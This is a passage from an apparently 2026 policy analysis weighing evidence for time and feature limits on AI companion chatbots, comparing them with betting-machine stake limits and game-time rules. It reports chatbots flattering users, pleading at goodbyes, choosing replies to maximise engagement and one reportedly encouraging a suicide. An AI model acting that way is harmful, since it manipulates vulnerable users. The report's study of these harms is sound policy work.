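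An average effect of zero can also mean that some users benefit while others are harmed. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), which draws on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions, argues that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a person brings to it. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites a study with similarly mixed results. Users described emotional support and a chance to rehearse social situations, but a comparison over time found more signs of distress among companion users. If this is right, a cap would help some users and take something useful from others, even if the average effect stayed the same.

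### Rare and severe harm

Lawsuits over the deaths of young users have done more to drive the new laws than any of these trials, and the trials can't show whether such cases are common. If a severe harm affected one user in 10,000, a trial of 2,000 people would most likely include no cases. If it included none, the true rate could still be as high as one in 670, since the usual upper limit is three divided by the number of people.

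Even a rare harm can affect many people. Of the British adults in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 4% had been using AI every day for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. Nationally, that would be about two million people, so a harm that affected one in 10,000 of them would affect 200 people. Most participants who used AI for these purposes used general assistants such as ChatGPT, so limits that cover only dedicated companion apps would miss much of this use.

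Researchers would need companies' conversation records linked to medical data to detect such harm, rather than another month-long trial. Trials must also keep participants safe, so they are poorly suited to observing the worst outcomes.

### Which features have evidence against them

The table separates features that researchers have tested without finding harm from features that nobody in these studies tested for harm.

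| Feature | Effect on use or attachment | Effect on the user's life | Causal evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Most people prefer it | Surer of being right, less willing to make amends, slightly less satisfied with other people | Moderate, over minutes to weeks |
| Simulated affection | More attachment, with a peak at moderate doses | No change in emotional or social health after four weeks | Good for attachment, none for health |
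| Pleas at the goodbye | More messages after the goodbye | Not measured | Indirect: people stay without enjoying it more |
| Replies chosen to keep people talking | Longer conversations, more return visits | Not measured | Untested |
| Long daily use | Not applicable | Heavy users are lonelier and see people less | Weak: correlations only |
| Memory | Little change | No change after four weeks | Tested, none found |
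| Expressive voice | More minutes a day | No worse than text | Tested, none found |
| Customised characters | Some heavy users blame them | Self-reported addiction | Very weak |
| Notifications and daily rewards | Not tested | Not tested | Untested |

These findings make it harder to design a chatbot equivalent of the £2 stake limit. There is little or no causal evidence that the features easiest to check, such as minutes of use, notifications and rewards, harm users. Flattery has the most causal evidence against it but is among the hardest features to check. Regulators didn't face this trade-off with betting machines, because the stake was easy to check and also determined how much a player could lose.

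### A trial of daily limits

A better trial could show whether time spent with chatbots is itself harmful. Researchers would recruit adults who already talk to chatbots for more than two hours a day and randomly assign them to no limit or to a daily limit of two hours, one hour or 30 minutes, for six months. The limit would have to cover every chatbot on their devices, or participants would switch apps. The researchers would track loneliness, sleep, emotional health and time spent with other people.

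Half of each group would also get a chatbot without flattery, claims to have feelings or pleas to stay. If time spent causes the harm, people with tighter limits should do better. If the chatbot's behaviour causes it, the plainer version should help whatever the time limit. If loneliness drives heavy use, neither change would do much, and the strictest limit might make people feel worse.

Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations between two limits would take about 1,570 people in each group, or 6,300 in total, before allowing for dropouts. Adjusting for each person's health at the start would reduce that number considerably. A second set of participants should be new users, because limiting someone who is already attached also tests the effect of losing access. Anyone at risk of suicide would need support outside the trial and a way to lift the limit.

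A trial that restricts distressed teenagers would be harder to justify, but California's law may provide a substitute. From July 2027, companies must by default limit 17-year-olds to two hours a day, while 18-year-olds who have proved their age have no limit. Researchers could compare heavy users just under 18 with those just over it. Many people leave school or home at about that age, so researchers would also need to make the same comparison in a state without the limit, to see how much changes at 18 anyway.

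## What happened when companion features or playing time were restricted

Until someone runs a trial of daily limits, the closest evidence comes from three companies that took something away from chatbot users and two governments that limited children's gaming time. None of these cases provides all the information a regulator would want.

| Restriction | Who lost what | What they could switch to | What researchers measured | What they left unmeasured |
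|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | Users worldwide lost erotic roleplay | Other companion apps | The mood of Reddit posts | Time on the app, switching, later wellbeing |
| Character.AI, late 2025 | Under-18s lost open-ended chat | General assistants, small companion sites, an account with a false age | Users' posts and rival developers' accounts | Use, the share who moved, wellbeing |
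| GPT-4o, August 2025 and February 2026 | ChatGPT users lost one model | OpenAI's newer models, rival chatbots | Public posts on X | Use, the share who moved, wellbeing |
| China's game limits, 2019 and 2021 | Under-18s lost most of their permitted playing time | Adults' accounts, games that ignored the rule, short videos | Playtime for all ages together, and one survey of rural children | Recorded playtime of minors |
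| South Korea's night-time shutdown, 2011 to 2021 | Under-16s lost online games from midnight to 6 am | Play at other hours | Playtime as children reported it | Recorded playtime |

### Replika's change of character

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic roleplay for all users worldwide. This paid feature had let subscribers flirt and exchange sexual messages with their companion. After the change, the companion answered such messages with "let's change the subject". On 24 March the company let people who had joined before 1 February return to the old version.

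De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the update, the number of posts rose from 93 a day to 374, and the share with a negative tone rose by about 11 percentage points. That share had barely changed over the same weeks of 2022. The number of posts containing phrases from a list about mental health, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63, and forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

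Some users were distressed, but the numbers are small. Researchers read 100 posts about serious mental health effects and found that 34 explicitly described a struggle and 32 blamed it on the change. The full set of posts came from 3,784 people, while Replika had about 2.5 million active users, and people who post on a companion forum are probably more attached than most. Some of the anger was also from customers who had lost something they paid for. Mentions of refunds rose from 3 to 321, five times the number of posts that matched the mental health list.

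The data stop at the end of February, when negative posts were still unusually common, so the study cannot show how long the grief lasted or whether anyone was better off by the summer.

De Freitas and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Those who imagined that their companion had turned cold rated their mourning at 51 out of 100, against 8 for those who imagined no change. When the imagined scenario included an offer to restore the old version, the ratings were 39 for a cold companion and 16 for no change. The offer nearly halved the effect of the coldness.

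Users seem to mourn because they feel that the original companion is gone. Even an improvement can make them mourn. The mourning score was 40 when a companion became able to love hundreds of people at once, compared with 21 when it got better at language and 14 when it stayed the same. Losing erotic roleplay or warmth felt like a bigger break in the companion's identity than losing its facial expressions.

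If that explanation is right, a daily time limit should cause less grief than a limit on affection or memory, because the companion is the same when the user comes back. Nobody appears to have tested this, and all the answers are about imagined updates.

### Character.AI closes its chats to children

Character.AI came closer to testing a time limit. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours of chat a day, and it told Fortune (2025) that this limit would "ramp down in the coming weeks". Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters.

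This was a dose-reduction experiment on a very large number of children. The company would know how many minutes each account used under each limit, but it has apparently published no results. The Decoder reports the chief executive's figure that users of all ages averaged 80 minutes a day, so the first stage probably affected only a minority. Outsiders can see only totals. Jones's *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* reports Similarweb's estimate of about 184 million website visits a month, which doesn't separate out under-18s.

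Even the number of children affected is uncertain. SiliconANGLE (2025) put it at about 10% of 20 million users, or two million. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025), a Pew Research Center survey that ended 20 days before the announcement, found that 9% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they used Character.AI, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. That is roughly 1.9 million people in the United States alone. Some of them may have tried it only once, but the two figures are hard to reconcile unless many minors had registered as adults. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young users, describes the age limits as easy to get round with a false age.

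The evidence on wellbeing consists of what teenagers wrote. One said "I cried over it for days", in a Reddit post quoted in Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classed as probably written by teenagers. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or distress. But the posts also describe dependence and disrupted schoolwork, so some of the teenagers who grieved may also have stood to benefit from the restrictions.

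Some Character.AI users certainly moved to other companion sites, though nobody has counted them. For *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism interviewed developers of small companion sites who recruited Character.AI's former users on Reddit. One of them, Dennis Colley, described his core users as "16 to 25, give or take". Another, Minh Luong, gained his first 10,000 users through Reddit comments and a few paid TikTok influencers. His site, OpenCharacter, now has 100,000 users, and he collected no data on their ages.

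Some of these substitutes look worse than the original. The reporters found popular characters built around incest and self-harm, and many sites checked age with only a tickbox. Noé Campo, who runs a site called Seewa AI, could read every conversation although the site promised encryption. He had also automated emails to users who went quiet, such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" On the other hand, Luong said that his average user spent about 30 minutes a day on the site, well below Character.AI's 80. (Both figures come from the companies, and they may not count time in the same way.)

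Character.AI has since restricted adults too, tightening the limits on free use for commercial reasons. 404 Media described the user base as more uniformly upset than any its reporter had seen. Anger at losing free messages is weak evidence of harm, since customers rarely like getting less than they did before.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. On 7 August 2025 it replaced the model with GPT-5, giving almost no notice, then restored GPT-4o within days after protests. On 13 February 2026 it retired the model after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI had described GPT-5 as reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance", so for some users the change worked like a limit on the chatbot's affection, although they could still use ChatGPT as much as before.

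In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 posts on X from the first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts.

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the same hashtag until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or the relationship and 28% said nothing else was equivalent. Only 2.3% of classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives, but this doesn't show how many people switched, because someone who moved happily to a rival chatbot would have had no reason to keep posting under a hashtag for saving the old one.

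Posting peaked around the second removal, despite the notice. The peak is weak evidence against giving notice, because by then the protesters had organised and the removal was final. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) reports that reactions also differed between users writing in Japanese and in English, so a restriction that draws little protest in one country may draw more in another.

Switching has been measured properly only among software developers. *When the Model Retires* (2026) traced what open-source projects did when a provider shut down the model they used. It found that 8% moved to another provider, while 68% to 74% stayed with the same one, typically using the designated successor. Developers replacing a software component are a poor guide to how people who have lost a confidant would behave. Still, the result suggests that a company can keep most of its customers if it offers them something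 close to what it took away.

### China's limits on playing time

China's rules on human-like chatbots took effect only in July 2026, and no published study appears to have measured their effect on use, compliance or evasion. Its limits on games are older. From November 2019, companies could let under-18s play online games for at most 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and not at all between 10 pm and 8 am. From September 2021, under-18s could play only from 8 pm to 9 pm on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

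Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, tested China's 2019 playtime rule with records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The data covered 7 billion hours of play on 2.4 billion player profiles in China, from 11 weeks before the rule to 11 weeks after it. The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week.

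Heavy play rose slightly, from 0.77% of profiles to 0.88%, and average play rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. Heavy play also became somewhat more likely among 10,000 profiles that were active in every week. The rule probably did not cause the rise, since heavy play increased by more in Belgium, Poland and Sweden over the same weeks. Heavy play rose again after the stricter rule of 2021, from 0.44% to 0.59%.

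The study is often a first resort for people who think time limits fail, but its data could hardly have shown success. Unity's records contain no ages. Tencent, the largest Chinese games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playtime on its games in September 2020. Suppose that they also accounted for 6.4% of heavy players in Unity's data, and that the rule stopped every one of them:

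**0.77% × (1 − 0.064) = 0.72%**

Even a perfectly effective rule would have lowered heavy play by 0.05 percentage points, which is less than it actually rose. The researchers had decided in advance to treat only a twofold change in the odds as practically important. Minors may have made up a larger share of players before the rule, but even if that share was 20%, a perfectly effective rule would have lowered heavy play only to 0.62%.

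Zendle and colleagues acknowledge the missing ages but still think the most likely explanation is that the policy was ineffective. They also note that Unity's customers are mostly small developers. If large companies such as Tencent obeyed the rule and small ones did not, children might have moved to the small companies' games, and play in this part of the market would rise even as children's total play fell. The result could therefore mean that the policy failed, that it shifted play to other games, or that it succeeded. It does rule out a large fall in heavy play across this part of the market.

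A much smaller study points the other way. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, surveyed 459 rural adolescents in September 2021, just as the stricter rule began, and again six and twelve months later. Reported playing time fell from 3.5 to 2.6 hours a week among those whose answers had suggested smartphone addiction, and from 2.7 to 2.4 among the others, a fall of about 18% for the whole group.

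The addicted group's average score on the addiction scale fell from 41 to 30, below the cut-off. Part of that fall would have happened without any law, because many people picked for unusually high scores will score closer to the average next time. But the average for all 459 people also fell, by about 13%, which this effect cannot explain. Social anxiety in the addicted group hardly changed.

The study had no comparison group outside the rule, and children may under-report play that the law forbids, so I trust the direction of its result more than the size. It did measure children who were subject to the rule, whereas the Unity study measured behaviour accurately but mostly among people the rule did not cover.

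Neither study suggests that the limits were impossible to evade. Yang and colleagues cite national figures showing that about 24% of minors still played for three hours or more a week in 2022, when the legal maximum was three hours in an ordinary week. Children used relatives' identity documents, got family members to pass facial recognition checks, or borrowed or bought adult accounts. Many also turned to short videos. China requires players to register under their real names, a stricter check than most American chatbot laws require, so evasion in California could easily be worse.

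### South Korea's night-time shutdown

In 2011 South Korea barred online game companies from serving under-16s between midnight and 6 am. It repealed this "Cinderella law" in 2021. Yang and colleagues describe the law as outdated and basically ineffective by then. Internet use reportedly declined only in the law's first two years. Zendle and colleagues cite an analysis of children's own reports that also suggested the law had not reduced playtime.

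The law restricted when children could play, not how long, so a child could play just as much by starting earlier. It might have improved sleep without reducing play. A ban on chatbot notifications at night should likewise be judged by whether teenagers sleep better rather than by how much they chat.

Belgium banned loot boxes, which are random rewards that players pay for, but Zendle and colleagues cite research that found widespread non-compliance. A companion app's daily rewards are about as easy for an inspector to spot as loot boxes, but a ban on them would still require inspections.

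### Break reminders

No published experiment appears to have tested break reminders in a companion chatbot, although New York and China already require them. Character.AI showed users notices about time spent before it closed chat to minors. Dataconomy (2025) reports that use by under-18s declined noticeably after the company introduced these and other safeguards. The others included parental tools, filtered characters and limits on romantic dialogue, and the report gives no figures, so the notices could account for all of the decline or none of it.

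The required reminders would be unusually easy to evaluate because they appear at a fixed time. If New York's three-hour notice works, more conversations than usual should end just after the three-hour mark. For example, if 4% of the conversations still going at three hours normally end within the next five minutes, and 10% do once the notice is introduced, the notice stopped about 6% of them. A company could work this out from its logs in a day. To see whether people came back later, it could withhold the notice from a random group in a place where the law does not require it.

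### Distress from the restriction itself

Some roulette players must have resented the £2 limit, but restricting a companion whose messages have expressed love for the user can feel like losing a partner or a friend. The people who feel this most strongly are likely to be the dependent users the restriction is meant to help.

Grief does not show that the restriction was a mistake, since people also grieve when they leave a bad relationship. Judging the restriction requires knowing how users are doing six months or a year later, and none of these cases provides that information. Even so, a regulator should count the distress as a harm, particularly when some of those affected may be at risk of suicide.

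*The GPT-4o Shock* recommends gradual changes, clear notice and a period when the old and new versions run side by side. This may well help, but there is little evidence for it. Character.AI reduced its time limit over four weeks and teenagers still grieved, though nobody knows how they would have reacted to an overnight ban.

The case for limiting only new users is stronger, because they have not yet formed an attachment that the rule could break. Replika in effect did this when it offered the old version only to people who had joined before February 2023. But the heaviest existing users keep the unrestricted product, and old accounts become worth buying. This matters less for a rule that protects minors, because an exempt user who is 13 today turns 18 within five years, and the exemption would then expire without further change in the law.

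New York's bans on chatbots claiming to have feelings and on most personal memory take effect on 1 January 2027, with no exception for existing users. A teenager who has confided in the same character for a year could find overnight that it seems colder and remembers less. That closely resembles the imagined update that produced the most mourning in the Replika research. Companies could soften the change by starting it early and explaining it.

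### Models that no provider controls

Gamblers who wanted to avoid the £2 limit could use an unlicensed website, but they still needed an operator to take their bets and pay their winnings. A chatbot user doesn't need an operator, because developers of open-weight models publish the trained model, and anyone with a good enough computer can download it and run it at home. No company can then end the session after an hour, and the user can instruct the model to be as affectionate as they like.

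Users who move to another service often take their character with them. When the Soulmate app shut down, some users tried to "reincarnate" their companion elsewhere, according to research that Lai describes. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), which studied Character.AI users on Reddit, recorded why they joined the app or moved to alternatives, and any migration tools the community had built. *Technically Love* (2026) found that complaints about filters commonly came with requests for or recommendations of less restrictive platforms.

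OpenCharacter made the technical part easy by letting people connect models they chose themselves, including open models that had no safeguards and would "pretty much say anything". A regulator can pursue a website like this, but it cannot recall model files that thousands of people have already downloaded.

How much this matters depends on how many people do it. If all 100,000 of OpenCharacter's users had come from the roughly two million under-18s whom Character.AI shut out, which is very unlikely, they would make up 5% of that group. If the other 95% had stopped using companions, OpenCharacter would have to be 20 times as harmful as Character.AI before the ban did more harm than good. But dozens of similar sites exist, many teenagers will have gone to general assistants, and those who take the trouble to set up an uncensored model are probably the most attached. The risk is concentrated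 in a small group and could easily fail to show up in an average across all users.

### The data that would settle it

Character.AI could answer half of the displacement question by releasing weekly minutes per account, broken down by age, from September 2025 to early 2026, and the number of new "adult" accounts on devices previously used by minors. The second figure would show how many children stayed by lying about their age.

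The other half requires following the same person across apps, which no chatbot company can do alone. Apple and Google already record time per app for their screen-time tools. With consent from families, researchers could compare 17-year-olds who used Character.AI before the ban with 18-year-olds who used it equally heavily, and calculate:

**Share displaced = extra minutes on other chatbots ÷ minutes lost on the restricted one**

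Suppose the 17-year-olds went from 80 minutes a day on Character.AI to none, and their time on other chatbots rose by 30 minutes. If the 18-year-olds kept using Character.AI as before and their time on other chatbots rose by 10 minutes, the ban caused 20 of the extra 30 minutes. So 25% of the lost Character.AI time (20/80) moved to other chatbots. The same records would show whether the remaining hour went to games, videos or time off the phone.

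Phone records would not include models running on a home computer, so the researchers would have to ask people about those directly. They would also need to survey sleep, mood and loneliness, because time spent does not measure whether anyone is better off. In 2023, Zendle and colleagues called for a secure way to link companies' behavioural data to users' ages and survey answers. California's time limits start in July 2027, so the researchers would have to take their first measurements before then.

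## Where the comparison between a bet and a conversation fails

Evidence from betting machines applies to chatbots only to the extent that a conversation works like a bet. People usually have a reasonable argument for the comparison, but it fits some chatbots much better than others.

### Unpredictable wins and steady warmth

A chatbot user never knows exactly what the next reply will be, which is why critics compare chatbots to slot machines. Shen and colleagues cite research that lists this randomness among features that may encourage addictive use.

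Psychologists call the slot machine's pattern *variable-ratio reinforcement*: a reward comes after an unpredictable number of actions. In the 1950s Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner found that pigeons on such a schedule pecked fast and rarely paused. Animals rewarded only some of the time also tend to keep trying for longer once the rewards stop, probably because they are used to long runs without one.

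A player who bets on a single roulette number wins once in 37 spins on average, but about half of all waits for a win end within 26 spins and one in 20 lasts more than 109. The chance of winning on the next spin is always 1 in 37, however long the player has waited.

A chatbot rewards its user far more steadily than a slot machine, which mostly doesn't give the player what they want. Nearly every message gets an answer, usually a friendly one, and Agarwal and colleagues found some form of support in 73% of the interactions they took from Reddit. Shen and colleagues attribute chatbots' pull to what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users get exactly what they want with very little effort.

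Some chatbot use does resemble playing a slot machine. On many apps, a user who dislikes a reply can keep asking for another until a good one appears. If one reply in five is good, this takes five tries on average, but the number varies unpredictably, so the user is rewarded on a variable-ratio schedule. Nobody seems to have measured how much heavy use consists of regenerating replies.

Another difference is that users can become attached to a particular AI companion. A roulette player who finds a terminal occupied can use the next one just as well. Users in the Replika research mourned a companion whose character had changed, even though the app still answered every message.

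Betting machines and chatbots may be most alike in offering an escape. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, in *Addiction by Design* (2012), described machine gamblers in Las Vegas who played more to stay absorbed in the game than to win. In 22 of the role-play cases that Shen and colleagues collected, people used chatbots to escape stress or disappointment.

If steady warmth keeps most users engaged, a limit on flattery or affection would address it, while a ban on random rewards would not. But a patchy limit could backfire, because a filter that blocks four out of five romantic replies makes a steady reward unpredictable, and some users will keep trying. One person in the Reddit collection left Character.AI for an unfiltered app because the filter was frustrating, and another spent a lot of time learning to get round ChatGPT's restrictions. Two anecdotes can't show that filters increase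 use, but a company could check by counting how often users retry after a refusal.

### The dispute over "AI addiction"

Psychiatrists classify gambling disorder as an addiction. Gaming disorder is more contested, but it is in the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, ICD-11. A gaming disorder diagnosis requires impaired control, growing priority over other activities and continued play despite harm, usually over 12 months. Chatbot use has no such diagnosis, and critics cited by Shen and colleagues object that there is too little evidence that people suffer consequences or cannot function.

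The Reddit collection only partly answers them. Of its 334 entries, 197 mentioned at least one symptom of addiction. Only 63 (19%) described conflict with work, study or other parts of life, even though every writer reported addictive use. Some people will have left such conflict out of a short post, so the true share could be higher.

The usual checklist for addiction also fits relationships badly. Agarwal and colleagues looked for six signs adapted from the psychologist Mark Griffiths. One is using the chatbot to manage one's mood. Another is "attachment to chatbot", adapted from a sign that originally meant needing more of an activity to get the same effect. By that standard, someone who is very fond of her sister and phones her whenever she feels upset shows two signs of addiction. Failed attempts to stop and damage to the rest of a person's life are much better evidence.

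What helped people recover matters more for policy than the label. People had tried to cut down or quit in 28 of the posts that Shen and colleagues examined, but found it helpful in only 13. Among role-players, substitutes such as drawing, writing stories or a new hobby helped in 18 of 19 posts. Spending time with real people helped all four of the companion-attached users who tried it, but none of the three role-players. These groups are tiny and self-selected. But a cap forces people to cut down without giving them anything else to do, so it may work better if they are also offered a substitute activity.

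### No quantity that works like a stake

Unlike minutes of chat, a stake has a fixed link to at least one real harm, the money lost. So the stake's use as a proxy for wider gambling harm, including debt, family breakdown and suicide, does not show that minutes are an acceptable proxy too.

Someone who stakes £20 on each of 100 roulette spins loses £54 on average. At £10 a spin, the average loss is £27 if the player does not play more. The stake also limits the most a player can lose in a given time. Wardle, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Is the economic model of gambling dependent on problem gambling?*, mention a customer who spent more than £13,000 in one session on a betting terminal. Losing that much at £2 a spin would take at least 6,500 spins, or 36 hours at the fastest pace.

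If a cap cuts someone's chatbot use from four hours a day to two, the harm it prevents depends on how harm builds up with time spent. The table shows four possibilities.

| How harm depends on time | Harm prevented by cutting four hours to two |
|---|---|
| Every hour is equally harmful | 50% |
| Only time beyond the third hour does harm, for example by replacing sleep | 100% |
| Each extra hour adds less than the one before (harm grows with the square root of time) | 29% |
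| Harm comes from a reply in a crisis, which the user raises early in the conversation | About 0% |

Nobody knows which row is most accurate, and the answer may differ between users. The existing trials can't settle this because their participants chatted for only minutes a day. We therefore don't know how halving someone's chat time would affect their dependence.

The last row concerns the worst outcomes. Rauh and colleagues list several reported cases, including one in which a Character.AI chatbot allegedly contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide and another in which a Chai chatbot reportedly encouraged a man to end his life. Long use may have contributed to some such cases. But one reply to a suicidal person can do more damage than months of ordinary chat, and it can come in the first minute. By contrast, someone playing roulette on a betting machine can lose no more than £2 on the first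 spin, whatever state they are in.

Crisis protocols address this danger more directly than a cap on messages or minutes does. They set a safety standard for what a chatbot does in an emergency, and a maximum stake includes nothing comparable.

### What a limit takes away

Gamblers value their play too, but ministers still cut the maximum stake in 2019. Users may enjoy a chatbot, but that is likewise not enough to rule out limits on its engagement features.

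The products still differ in how they can benefit users. A person who stakes a total of £1,000 on roulette gets back £973 on average, and any other benefit has to come from enjoying the game. A chatbot can provide lasting benefits, for example by explaining a tax form or helping with a job application.

General assistants also mix these uses together. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI data showing that work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests and that advice overtook writing as a use. Advice can be the most useful thing a chatbot offers someone with nobody else to ask, but flattery can also do damage there, and a timer would limit helpful and harmful advice alike.

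People who feel addicted to a chatbot sometimes say it also helped them. In the collection by Shen and colleagues, one user who relied on a "comfort bot" credited it with helping them work through trauma and seek medical care. A strict cap might have either freed this person from the chatbot sooner or delayed that care.

Whether a cap does good overall depends partly on what share of the hours it blocks would have been harmful. Suppose one in ten would have been harmful and the other nine useful. The cap then does good overall only if a harmful hour does more than nine times as much damage as a useful hour does good. If half would have been harmful, a harmful hour only has to do more damage than a useful hour does good.

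Heavy users probably spend a larger share of their hours harmfully on a companion app than on ChatGPT, where some of them are writing software or studying. A time limit on general assistants would therefore need stronger evidence than the same limit on companions.

### A fixed wheel and a changing model

Betting machines change too. Suppliers release new games, and after 2019 operators had good reason to promote the faster slots, but each game stays the same. The house edge in roulette, for example, is the same for every player on every day, so a tester can certify the game once and an inspector can check that terminals run the certified version.

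Customers choose a companion's personality and history, and it then adapts to what they tell it. The companion an inspector tests therefore differs from the one any customer talks to. Companies also update their models constantly, and Rauh and colleagues describe their findings as a snapshot of November 2025.

This makes testing a continuing job. Finding a fault that occurs in one reply in 1,000 takes about 3,000 replies, so if a company changed its model every fortnight, testing for that fault alone would take 78,000 replies a year. Testing ten types of character would take 780,000. Software could collect and sort most of these fairly cheaply, but the regulator would need permanent access to the product.

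A harder problem is that a system tuned for engagement can reach the same result in another way. Chai's system, for example, sent whichever of four drafts it rated most engaging. If every reply the model might write were ranked from 0 (least engaging) to 100 (most engaging), the best of four random drafts would have an average rank of 80.

Suppose a new rule always forbids the best draft, perhaps because it claims to miss the user. The system then has to send the second best, whose average rank depends on the number of drafts, *n*:

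**Average rank of the second-best draft = 100 × (n − 1)/(n + 1)**

With four drafts the rank falls to 60, so the rule makes the chatbot less engaging. But the company could bring the rank back to 80 by drafting nine replies instead, which would cancel the rule's whole effect on engagement while every reply it sent still obeyed the rule.

This assumes that permitted replies can be as engaging as forbidden ones. If nothing else engages users as much as affection does, the rule would keep some of its effect. And if the forbidden replies were the harmful ones, equally long conversations might still be less harmful. But a regulator could not assume either in advance. A bookmaker, by contrast, cannot take more than £2 on a £2 spin, however it redesigns the game. To earn more, it has to get the customer to play again or change games, which an outsider can see.

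The adaptability of chatbots has one advantage for regulators. A company can correct a fault in every copy of its chatbot within hours, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an overly agreeable update. It can also apply a limit to one troubled user without affecting anyone else.

### Who profits from heavy use

Gambling companies depend on the customers who stake the most. NatCen's *Online gambling* (2022) describes 139,152 online accounts from seven large operators in the year to June 2019. The 10% of accounts that staked the most provided 79% of revenue. According to Vixio's *UK Study Affirms Online Gambling Dependence On High-Rollers*, Forrest and McHale found that the top 5% alone provided just over two thirds. They warned that hard limits could pose "an existential threat" to licensed operators if the limits cut off much of this revenue.

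Many of these customers are at risk. Wardle and colleagues surveyed regular sports bettors in late 2020 and found that the 14.1% who scored 3 or more on the problem-gambling screen accounted for 43.5% of spending, an average of 4.7 times as much per person as the others. Their share of spending on online casino games was over 80%. People reported roughly what they had wagered, which is more than they lost. An earlier study that Wardle and colleagues cite attributed 20% to 30% of spending on betting terminals to problem gamblers. That is probably too low, because the survey it used did not record monthly amounts above £501 for most activities.

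Betting companies depend on their heaviest users, but a chatbot company that charges a flat subscription can lose money on them. The research firm SemiAnalysis bought every OpenAI and Anthropic plan and ran coding tasks until it hit the limits. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* reports that ChatGPT's $200 plan allowed up to $14,000 of use a month at the prices developers pay, and that OpenAI began to lose money once a customer used 5.7% of that, or about $800. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already written in January 2025 that the company was losing money on this plan because people used it more than expected, according to TechRadar's *People are starting to think ChatGPT is too cheap*.

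This protects lonely people less than it seems to. Coding agents process vastly more text than someone typing messages to a friend, so a companion user may stay profitable even at several hours a day. Companies that sell subscriptions also still benefit from habitual use. Tom's Guide's *The math doesn't work* says typical subscribers stay well below the loss-making level and cheap plans hook users. The ideal subscriber for such a company returns often enough never to cancel but does not stay long. A cap on session length might even save the company money, while a ban on prompts to return could lose it customers.

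*Advertising* gives companies more reason to value time, because a longer visit leaves room for more ads. OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by October they ran in 83 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief put the business at $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion after a spike on Cyber Monday. (Both figures project a short period over a full year.)

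OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users and that ads help pay for the free version. Ad revenue of $2 billion a year comes to less than $2 per user, so an extra hour of one user's time is worth very little so far. The incentive to prolong conversations will strengthen if ads become more lucrative. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could trust a model's accuracy if a company trained it to earn advertising revenue. This is an argument about incentives and doesn't show that ads have changed ChatGPT's replies.

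*In-app purchases* come much closer to gambling revenue, because the people who care most about a character can keep paying. An article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *月入300万美金的“AI版模拟人生”，抢了AI社交产品的饭碗？* (2026), describes Enjoy-AI Town, where users live a simulated life among AI characters. Users buy one currency to pay for food and gifts, which raise a character's intimacy level. Higher levels unlock hugs, kisses and raising a child together. A second currency pays for new story chapters, and subscriptions make relationships advance faster.

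The app took in $3.0 million in the 30 days to 28 November 2026, 86% of it from the United States. Revenue was 4.7 times that of the previous 30 days, while downloads rose by 74%, so most of the growth came from higher spending per download. The company made the free currency harder to earn in August, but revenue hardly changed in September, so that decision alone is unlikely to explain the jump in November.

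Maoxiang, a companion app from TikTok's owner ByteDance, earns its money in very small amounts. Huxiu's *字节最没存在感APP，年轻人抢着充钱* (2026) reports that its largest source of in-app revenue is the one-yuan top-up (about 14 US cents), and that some users spend more than 1,000 yuan without noticing. In 2025 revenue rose while monthly users fell. The article attributes this to more charges and to users who had invested too much time and money in their characters to leave, though some did move to other apps.

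### The products most like a betting machine

Parts of the comparison hold for chatbots in general. Users of both products can switch to a substitute, and heavy users probably bear more of the harm. In the NatCen survey, among people who had cut down their online gambling, 19% of those with the largest losses found it difficult, compared with 2% of those who had made a profit. The link between heavy chatbot use and harm is less certain because the evidence is correlational. Whether a company profits from heavy use depends mainly on what it charges for, so an app's price list is a good guide to how well the comparison fits.

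| Product | What keeps people using it | What heavy use earns the company | Fit with a betting machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid random draws in a companion app, such as Linky's cards | Unpredictable rewards | More with every draw | Close |
| Gifts, levels and paid chapters, as in Enjoy-AI Town and Maoxiang | Attachment and visible progress | More with every purchase | Fairly close |
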